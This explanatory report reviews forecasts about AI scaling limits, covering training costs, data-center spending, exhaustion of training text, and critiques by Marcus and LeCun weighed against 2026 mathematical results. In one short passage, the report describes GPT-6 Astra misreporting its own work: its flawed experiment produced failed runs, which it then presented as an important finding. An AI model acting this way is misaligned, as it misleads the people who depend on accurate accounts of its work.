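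A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years to build. It costs nearly three times as much as the search for the Higgs boson. Because its owner can use it for years and for many models, a developer can have access to a $38 billion data center without ever running a $13 billion training job on it.

### How the cost forecasts turned out

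The table compares the main dates in Lohn and Musser's extension of the 2018 trend with what happened.

| Point on the trend | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One run uses a million petaFLOPS-days (8.6 × 10^25 FLOP) | End of 2021 | Reached in early 2025 |
| One run costs $13.25 billion, like the Higgs search | May 2023 | No known run has cost this much |
| One run costs $450 billion, their figure for a year of Apollo | October 2024 | No run, but five companies' total capital expenditure was near this in 2025 and well past it in 2026 |
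| One run needs every AI chip in every data center for three years | December 2025 | Nothing close |

The first model known to have passed a million petaFLOPS-days was probably Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, a little over three years later than the trend predicted. Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break. They were also right to think it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the whole search for the Higgs boson. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, but if it divided the money as in earlier years, all its final training runs together would have cost less than $12.5 billion.

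The optimists did worse on this point. Greg Brockman predicted that the trend would last another five years, but it did not last even at OpenAI, where GPT-4 fell short of it by a factor of 80.

But growth fell behind the trend while a medium-sized company could still afford the biggest projects. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and GPT-3 about $4.6 million, thousands of times less than the $20 billion that Carey thought a technology giant might pay. The forecasters correctly predicted when the trend would break, but the spending limit they described did not cause the break. A more likely cause is that, before ChatGPT, nobody had a product that would justify spending much more.

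Lohn and Musser's estimate of the chip supply was also far too high, as they suspected. They assumed 35 million chips a year and a working life of three years, which gives 105 million chips as fast as Nvidia's A100. An H100 is about three times as fast, so this equals roughly 35 million H100-equivalents. Even after three years of the boom, manufacturers had sold only about 20 million. The compute used for training still grew fivefold a year, because training runs started from such a small share of the supply.

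Lohn and Musser overstate Apollo's cost, which makes the current spending look less extraordinary by comparison. They put the program's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, but NASA's entire budget peaked in 1966 at about $6 billion, or 0.7% of a roughly $800 billion economy, and Apollo was only part of that. The 2.2% looks like Apollo's share of federal spending. Its share of GDP was nearer 0.4%. The same share of today's GDP would be about $130 billion, which is less than the five companies now spend every quarter.

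Forecasts made after the boom was under way could still be too low. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, assumed that training costs were doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's latest figure is 3.5-fold a year.

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to 2030

By 2024, researchers had moved the expected limit several years into the future. CNAS projected that private companies alone could pay for runs with about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published the same year, examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year under four mainly physical constraints: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and what it called the latency wall.

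The latency wall exists because training is partly sequential. Each adjustment of the parameters must finish before the next begins, and within each adjustment the calculation passes through the model's layers in order. Extra chips can share the work within an adjustment, but they can't remove the time signals take to travel between chips. Past some size, a model would need more adjustments than the developer has time for, however many chips the developer owned.

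The study concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. According to The Decoder, that is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power and chip production were the tightest constraints. The study assessed only what developers could do, so it would not be wrong if they chose to spend the money on something else.

Reaching that level by the end of 2030 takes a 400-fold increase from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If no one has yet exceeded Grok 4, compute must now grow about 4.5-fold a year, faster than the rate the study tested. If Grok 4's training run cost $1 billion and computing power per dollar improves 49% a year, a run of that size would cost roughly $45 billion.

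Training runs will probably stop getting longer before then, which would remove one source of growth in compute. Epoch AI found that runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, contributing about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Runs should reach that length around 2027. Once they stop getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is less than half of the study's figure but 160 times Grok 4's compute.

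Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, again judged that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might not last that long. All of these became active concerns in 2026.

### How long until AI spending reaches a given share of GDP?

Spending can't grow much faster than the economy forever. The time left before it reaches a chosen ceiling is

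t = ln(s/s0) / ln((1+g)/(1+n))

Here s0 is today's spending as a share of GDP, s is the ceiling on that share, g is the yearly growth of spending and n is the yearly growth of GDP. Epoch AI expects the world's capital expenditure on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP, so s0 is 3%. The table assumes that GDP grows 5% a year in current dollars and uses three growth rates for spending: the four companies' increase over the past year (84%), the trend since GPT-4 (70%), and the slower growth implied by Fitzgerald's guess of $1 trillion for 2027 (37%).

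| Ceiling, as a share of US GDP | Spending grows 84% a year | 70% a year | 37% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 20% | 3.4 years | 3.9 years | 7.1 years |

If spending kept growing 70% a year, it would reach 10% of US GDP in the middle of 2029 and 20% by late 2030. Twenty percent is slightly more than American businesses and households now invest in everything, including housing. Investors would probably not spend that much unless AI had already changed the economy.

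The growth rate matters much more than the ceiling. If spending grows 70% a year, doubling the ceiling allows only 17 more months of growth. Measuring spending against the world economy is fairer, because not all of the spending is American. This lowers the starting share, s0, to almost 1% and adds just over two years. Slowing spending growth to 37% a year adds about the same amount of time at the 10% ceiling, and more at higher ceilings.

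Faster economic growth would also push the date back. If AI raised GDP growth to 30% a year, spending that grew 70% a year would reach 10% of GDP in 4.5 years instead of 2.5. Epoch AI argues that the present pace can continue for long only if something like this happens.

The leading developers have a little more room to grow than the total suggests, since they can take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. They would hold about 80% of the supply within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, total spending would have to more than double every year, even with chips improving. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029.

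### Cash flow, voters and the fall in AI shares

Investors may lose patience long before spending approaches any of these ceilings. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* included a projection that the five companies' capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Ehsan's figures for the first nine months of the year show capital expenditure of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, the first time spending was higher in records going back to 2011. A year earlier, the five had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

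They covered the difference at their shareholders' expense. Share buybacks fell 83%, to $13.6 billion. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing, and Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017.

Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity. Alphabet's shares still fell almost 13% in a day after its results, the worst day in the company's history.

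A larger fall followed on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections. Voters had backed limits on data centers and the Democrats had done well, so investors feared that construction would slow. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent high, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 15% during the day (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, rose to a record. On December 4 the Nasdaq Composite was still slightly below its November 5 close.

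A fall in share prices need not reduce spending, because the big companies have mostly committed themselves already. By the end of September, Alphabet alone had promised $924 billion in future purchases. Spending is more at risk at smaller firms that depend on borrowing and on projects that need local permission. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. In that case, even companies with plenty of money could lack space for their chips.

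The companies' spending plans for 2026 and their hints about 2027 date from before the November fall. Their next results, in early 2027, will provide the first real evidence of whether the fall changed their plans. Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic, but that was also before the fall.

### Did the spending refute the limit or postpone it?

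The cost forecasts greatly underestimated what companies would pay, which supports the argument that spending refuted them. Forecasters who used the budgets of big science projects to estimate what AI companies could raise were badly wrong. Developers increased the compute of the largest runs more than a thousandfold between 2020 and 2025, whereas Lohn and Musser had expected them to rely less on compute. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

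Yet nobody is known to have paid for a training run that the forecasters called unaffordable. Grok 4 probably cost less than the $3.5 billion laser laboratory, the cheapest item on Lohn and Musser's list of comparisons. Developers kept costs down by increasing compute more slowly than the 2018 trend and by buying cheaper computing. The investment boom removed a limit on how many chips the industry could own, but developers have not yet tested the limit on how much they can spend on one model.

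The argument that the slowdown has only been postponed is that the old calculation still works with new numbers. If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion in mid-2025, it will equal US GDP in about 2034. In Lohn and Musser's version of the trend, it reached that point in 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* expects the slowdown much earlier than 2034, between 2027 and 2029. The GDP calculation gives similar dates if investors stop at 5% or 10% of GDP and spending keeps growing at recent rates.

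The limit on spending is better described as postponed, though that doesn't mean the forecasters were nearly right. They correctly saw that spending couldn't grow exponentially forever, which few doubted, but they had no good way to tell at what level it would stop. Later forecasters have the same problem at higher levels of spending. A halt in budget growth would also be much milder than the word "limit" suggests. If chips kept improving at the recent rate, companies that spent the same amount every year would still get about 49% more computing power for it each year, and they would add the new chips to those they already had.

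## Did language models run out of training text?

Larger training runs usually need more text as well as more chips, and companies can't buy more text as readily as they buy chips. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated that developers would use up the supply of high-quality text around 2024. Developers kept training larger models after that date, partly by using text the forecast had left out and partly by finding substitutes for text.

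### How much good text was there?

Villalobos and colleagues counted text as high-quality if it had passed a test of usefulness, such as peer review, scrutiny by Wikipedia's editors or upvotes from readers. They estimated three kinds fairly directly, finding up to 1 trillion words in scientific papers (about 170 million papers at 6,000 words each), 0.6 to 1.8 trillion in digitized books and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in public computer code. They assumed that these three kinds would make up 30% to 50% of a high-quality training set, as they did in existing ones. From this, they estimated a total of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

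This method measures the supply of the kinds of text developers already preferred, in roughly the proportions they already used. It can't show how much other text would be suitable for training if those kinds ran short.

The largest training set in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words. One projection of demand extended the past trend, in which training sets doubled every 15.8 months. The other was based on the Hoffmann scaling law, under which training sets should grow with the square root of compute. The stock of high-quality text grew only 4% to 5% a year.

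| Kind of text | Estimated stock in words | Exhausted if the past trend continued | Exhausted if text followed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 9 trillion | Mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | Early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality, including ordinary web pages and social media | 741 trillion (69 trillion to 71,000 trillion) | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |

As a rough check, 2 trillion words doubling every 15.8 months would reach 9 trillion in about August 2025. That is later than either central estimate but within the range for the past trend.

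The paper predicted a possible slowdown only if developers did not find new sources of data or much more efficient methods. It also noted that companies with big budgets might pay for more data, especially in specialized subjects.

### Why text seemed scarcer than parameters

The Hoffmann recipe requires much more training text than the earlier one from Kaplan and colleagues. In the Hoffmann formula with the corrected constants, Gopher's limited training text added 0.132 to its loss and its limited size added only 0.050, so enlarging the model without adding text could have lowered its loss by at most 0.050.

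The blogger nostalgebraist drew the same lesson in a 2022 post: "Data, not size, is the currently active constraint". Villalobos and colleagues report that the post concluded there was only enough good text for a model 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Epoch AI points out that the post relied on the original, poorly fitted constants. Those constants imply that Gopher's limited text added about 0.25 to its loss, nearly twice the corrected figure. The bad fit exaggerated the shortage, but text still limited Gopher more than size did.

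Developers then used even more text than the Hoffmann recipe required, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) notes that Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, had about 600.

### The 2024 revision

Villalobos and colleagues published a much larger estimate of the stock in 2024, which Mohri and colleagues give as 200 to 500 trillion tokens. By then researchers had found that well-filtered web pages could train a model better than hand-picked collections, so much more of the public web became a possible source. The 2022 figure equals about 12 trillion tokens, if a token averages three-quarters of a word, so the estimate grew roughly 20- to 40-fold.

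The revision moved the date by only a few years because demand was growing so fast. It projected that models would use all public human text between 2026 and 2032, or a year or two earlier if developers kept training small models on extra text. It also covered text from closed platforms and private messages, which a company might license or already own. This text could raise the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Much of it is private conversation, and several rival companies control it.

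Villalobos and colleagues also became more optimistic. They now thought developers would probably overcome the shortage by using data more efficiently and by training models on other kinds of data and on text written by models.

### Reading the same text again

Most early language models saw each piece of text only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repeating text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula in which each further pass adds less than the last. By this formula, four passes over a dataset are worth about as much as one pass over a dataset 3.7 times as large. Sixteen passes are worth one pass over a dataset about 10.5 times as large,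 and no amount of repetition raises that figure above about 16.

The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition, because a model can start memorizing its training text and get worse at predicting other text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of their comparable runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass would have given. A second pass was still worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. On average, repeated text fell to half the value of new text after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

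On a fixed collection of text, the best number of training passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. This makes it harder for developers to keep training larger models on the same web text, though repetition is safer when the ratio of tokens to parameters is high. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that uneven repetition can also waste compute. In the worst setting for the largest model, about a third of the compute was wasted, even though repeated documents supplied only a tenth of the tokens.

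Developers can get more out of scarce text by spending more on compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, using only 200 million tokens of text. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages memorization by pulling parameters toward zero, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that this could match the best standard result with about a fifth of the text. They also trained one small model to imitate eight, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. However, frontier models are trained on tens of thousands of times more text, and the method may save less at that scale.

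### Better filtering, or less of it

Filtering was an inexpensive way to get good text from the web. One widely used open dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains 3.8 trillion tokens filtered from a pool of 240 trillion. But a strict filter leaves so little text that a large model has to be trained on it many times. In one experiment in *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the best-rated text began to get worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP, while adding lower-rated text kept helping.

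Mohri and colleagues compared training on an unfiltered 670-million-token sample of the web with training on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. They could even learn from extra pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

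By one projection, training on the full 240-trillion-token pool would overtake training on a standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so filtering still helps today. The exact figure is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The more important finding is that extra compute can make text that developers now discard useful for training.

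### Text written by models

Developers can also use compute to have one model write training text for another. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of text. When a third of the text was web pages rephrased by a model, training on large amounts of data reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with ordinary web pages alone. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and model-written textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so rephrasing probably helped partly by cleaning them up, which a good filter might also have done.

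In *It's All Training* (2026), a model with 600 million parameters trained entirely on synthetic text beat equivalent models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. But the synthetic text included questions, answers and worked reasoning, which resemble the tests much more than an encyclopedia does. Whatever model wrote that text was presumably trained on human writing, so the result doesn't show that human writing is unnecessary.

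Synthetic text also seems to stay useful through more repetition. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 kept improving over as many as 12 passes through such text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), several leading developers have put substantial compute into rephrasing text, and OpenAI named synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5.

### Paying people for answers and tasks

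Paying people to write ordinary text in bulk would be impractical. Suppose writers earned $45 an hour, the starting rate in a recruitment post described in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), and wrote 1,000 words an hour. Another 9 trillion words would cost about $400 billion and take 4.5 million full-time writers a year to write.

Companies buy small amounts of specialized material. *Feeding the machine* cites industry estimates that more than $10 billion was spent on training data in 2025, mostly by about five companies. That is about 2% of what the biggest American technology companies spent on capital projects that year. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). Lawyers can earn $400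 an hour for such work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

Much of this money now goes into reinforcement learning. A supplier provides an environment, which consists of a problem, a simulated workplace in which to solve it, and a way to check the answer. The model writes its own attempts, so one human-made task can produce a lot of training text. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit major gains in ability to using more compute for this kind of training. Shafaq News relays a TechCrunch report that leaders at Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments in a year.

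The method works best where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program. No simple test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so companies pay professionals to write detailed grading standards, according to 凤凰网. Even programming tasks can have bad checkers. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, and a review of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. Similar faults in training tasks would reward wrong answers or punish right ones. AI companies have begun to measure what purchased data contributes, and have blacklisted some suppliers. They can buy more tasks quickly, but reliable ones outside programming and mathematics take much more work to produce.

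### Was the forecast wrong?

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand quite accurately. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, so training sets passed the estimated 9 trillion words almost exactly when expected, and then kept growing.

The 2022 estimate misjudged the stock of usable text mainly because it treated quality as a fixed property of text. How much text is usable depends on the filter, the size of the model and the compute available. Spending helped provide larger models and more compute, but better filtering came from research and would have enlarged the supply even without an investment boom.

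The forecast was less wrong about the need for text. Reinforcement learning let developers improve models without a matching increase in human writing, but larger pretraining runs still need more of it. If compute grows fourfold a year, the text required under the Hoffmann recipe doubles each year. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, demand would reach 240 trillion in 2028, as much as the unfiltered web pool that Mohri and colleagues studied. That date falls within the 2024 revision's forecast period, which has only just begun, and slower growth in compute would push it back.

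Developers would then depend much more on repeated and model-written text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found larger efficiency gains from better data than from better models, but it did not test whether synthetic text can keep enlarging the supply without making models worse. The public experiments don't settle this either, because they used models far smaller than frontier models.

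## Did more scale fix the failings that critics said it could not fix?

Gary Marcus doubted that more text would fix language models' failings, even if developers could get it. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay for the science magazine Nautilus, he argued that the models lacked something that neither text nor computing power was likely to supply. The essay became one of the best-known method forecasts of the period.

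### What the essay claimed

Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Marcus described it as a technique for recognizing patterns, which works well when mistakes do little harm. His phone could find an old photograph of a rabbit, and missing one hardly mattered. He thought deep learning failed on cases too different from its training examples. For example, a Tesla in self-driving mode did not recognize a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road, and an image classifier labeled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it.

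Marcus saw the same weakness in GPT-3. With Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, he gave it a story about a thirsty person with a bad cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the juice and die. OpenAI then tried to fix such problems, but its new system wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of meditation.

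He had two objections to the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, which he did not think was the same as comprehension. The laws were also only observations, so they might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had for computer chips. He added that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". His evidence included DeepMind's paper on Gopher, in which larger models gained little on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

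Chinchilla beat Gopher later that month with the same compute, which somewhat weakened the Gopher evidence. Part of the apparent limit to scaling came from a mistake in how DeepMind had scaled Gopher.

Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software uses. If x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program works out that x is 14, and the same rule works for values of y that nobody has tried. A neural network learns from examples and may go wrong on cases far from those examples. In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, an old computer game, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and Marcus suspected that the networks lost because they couldn't rely on memory. He favored hybrids, which he called neurosymbolic. AlphaGo, for example, combined a neural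 network with a symbolic search through possible moves.

In the essay, Marcus said little about compositionality, the ability to understand a whole from its parts. He gave it more weight in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, a November 2023 post that lists six claims. He wrote that scale was not everything and that nobody had a serious solution to compositionality. He also predicted that models would keep making up facts, that they would remain unreliable, that misinformation was unlikely to go away soon, and that language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The list is firmer than the essay, where he qualified his remarks about the limits of scaling with "may" and "perhaps".

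### Questions that the next model could answer

Marcus had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, after it failed many of his test questions. He called it a "monumental experiment" in John Locke's theory that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He wrote that the experiment had so far failed because even huge amounts of data and compute had produced only superficial and unreliable knowledge. GPT-3 then answered many of the kinds of questions that GPT-2 had gotten wrong.

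In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander cited this history to predict that OpenAI would quickly fix many flaws in its image generator, DALL-E. Marcus objected, and Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, while an estimate that Alexander admitted was "irresponsible" put the human brain at 100 trillion. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was only 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. Alexander could not see how this showed that no larger system would ever reason well. Marcus had not named any kind of reasoning problem that such models would never solve.

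Alexander also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. If wrong answers proved that GPT-3 had no model of the world, they would prove the same about the child. One child is a tiny sample, but the example shows that a low score isn't enough to establish whether an ability is missing or just weak.

Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given question right, but he still saw no reason to think that the models had gained a real understanding of the world. He offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. The bet could not have settled their disagreement, which was about what the model's mistakes would mean.

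Alexander's own forecasts were easier to check. He gave a 97% chance that by 2030 there would be a deep-learning language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better. Marcus has since called GPT-4 a "huge advance". Alexander also gave a 66% chance of a model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps one that could beat a ten-year-old. That forecast also looks right, although he did not specify which questions the model would have to answer.

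Alexander's other forecasts concern how AGI will eventually work, so they cannot be settled yet. He gave a 40% chance that AGI would need no further major change in method, which means he thought it probably would need one. That view is much closer to Marcus's than the tone of the argument suggests.

### Do errors build up as a model writes?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked the essay in 2022 but soon became a prominent critic of language models himself. In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason to expect them to fail at long tasks. Suppose that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

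P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, the model gets 37% of 1,000-token answers right but only 0.005% of 10,000-token answers. LeCun concluded that developers could not fix this without a major redesign.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Real errors cluster in hard questions. If half of all questions carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 0.2% risk per token, the average risk is still 0.1%, but the model gets 57% of 1,000-token answers and 50% of 10,000-token answers right.

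The formula also assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often do, for example by writing "wait" and trying another approach. They write far more tokens before answering than earlier models did, so according to the formula they should do worse, but they do better on hard problems.

A simple extension shows how much recovery matters. Let the model work in steps, and let a checker catch a share c of the wrong ones, after which the model tries again. The chance that a wrong step survives is

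q = e(1 − c)/(1 − ec)

The table uses an initial error rate of 0.1% per step.

| Share of errors caught | Errors that survive, per step | Steps the model can take with an even chance of no surviving error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 690 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 6,900 |
| 99% | 0.001% | 69,000 |
| All | None | Unlimited |

A model with a perfect checker can therefore complete a task of any length, given enough attempts. Without one, it faces something like the problem LeCun described, in which errors compound as the output gets longer. Whether a task has such a checker is a good guide to where language models succeeded and failed in 2026.

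### Seventeen million lines without a mistake

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the points where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof and confirmed every step was valid.

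To have even a 50% chance of writing that many lines correctly without feedback, a model would have to average fewer than one mistake per 25 million lines or so. With Lean, it can make far more mistakes, because the checker rejects faulty steps and the model can try again.

Few people expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A group of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another Millennium problem, one of a famous set of mathematical questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

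It followed several other results. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had spent several weeks on an open problem that Claude Opus 4.6 then solved. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

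These results refute a strong version of the claim about compositionality. A long proof is made of parts, and each intermediate result has to fit exactly with the results that depend on it. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning struggled even with arithmetic, and that symbols were much better suited to complex reasoning. Four years later, language models were helping to settle some of the hardest questions in mathematics, though with symbolic software to check their work.

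In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but noted that a brilliant mathematician had guided Claude for months and that the work depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. The proof would fill about 250,000 pages, and nobody has yet drawn any general lessons from it. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had a similar complaint about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution.

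Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a remarkable feat that didn't lead to much else. A mathematician quoted in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) had already made the same comparison for the Navier–Stokes result, but to stress its historical importance. The comparison is poor in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the Claude models also write software, draft reports and answer questions about tax.

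Progress in programming also depends on checking. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates an important jump to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison described it as a modest improvement that suddenly made a group of much harder coding problems solvable. Fowler's page also includes an account by a programmer with almost 40 years' experience who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and has since shipped plenty of AI-written code.

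The strategy game Slay the Spire is a rough successor to the NetHack contest because it also generates a new sequence of rooms and monsters for every attempt. Over six months in 2026, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Slay the Spire is probably easier than NetHack, but it presents the kind of novelty that Marcus thought deep learning could not handle.

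### Work that a computer can't check

Models do much worse at jobs where success is a matter of judgment. In the fall of 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its employees' work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for a person. Employees would have had to reject or revise all of the work.

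GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Another model, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, put so much information into it that it was hard to read. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

Epoch AI published a second round in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them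 bad at checking their own writing.

The result is a little less damning than it sounds. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks once models can do them tends to leave only the ones they fail. The best average also rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, though the rounds may not be strictly comparable.

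Scores on freelance work are also low but rising. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio, is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase came from better software around the model. A client would still have preferred the professional's work on about five out of six projects.

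In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. Their group asked leading AI systems to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The gap is real, and models have improved much faster where a computer can check their work, but the scores above suggest that they are improving on open-ended tasks too.

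Marcus predicted something close to this in February 2025. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, he noted that developers kept demonstrating reasoning models on mathematics and coding, where they could generate large amounts of verified training data. He thought the method was unlikely to work well in the messier real world. This forecast was better than any in the 2022 essay because he explained his reasoning and specified where progress would and wouldn't come. The improvement in freelance work counts somewhat against it, but the pattern has held so far.

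### Do models still make things up?

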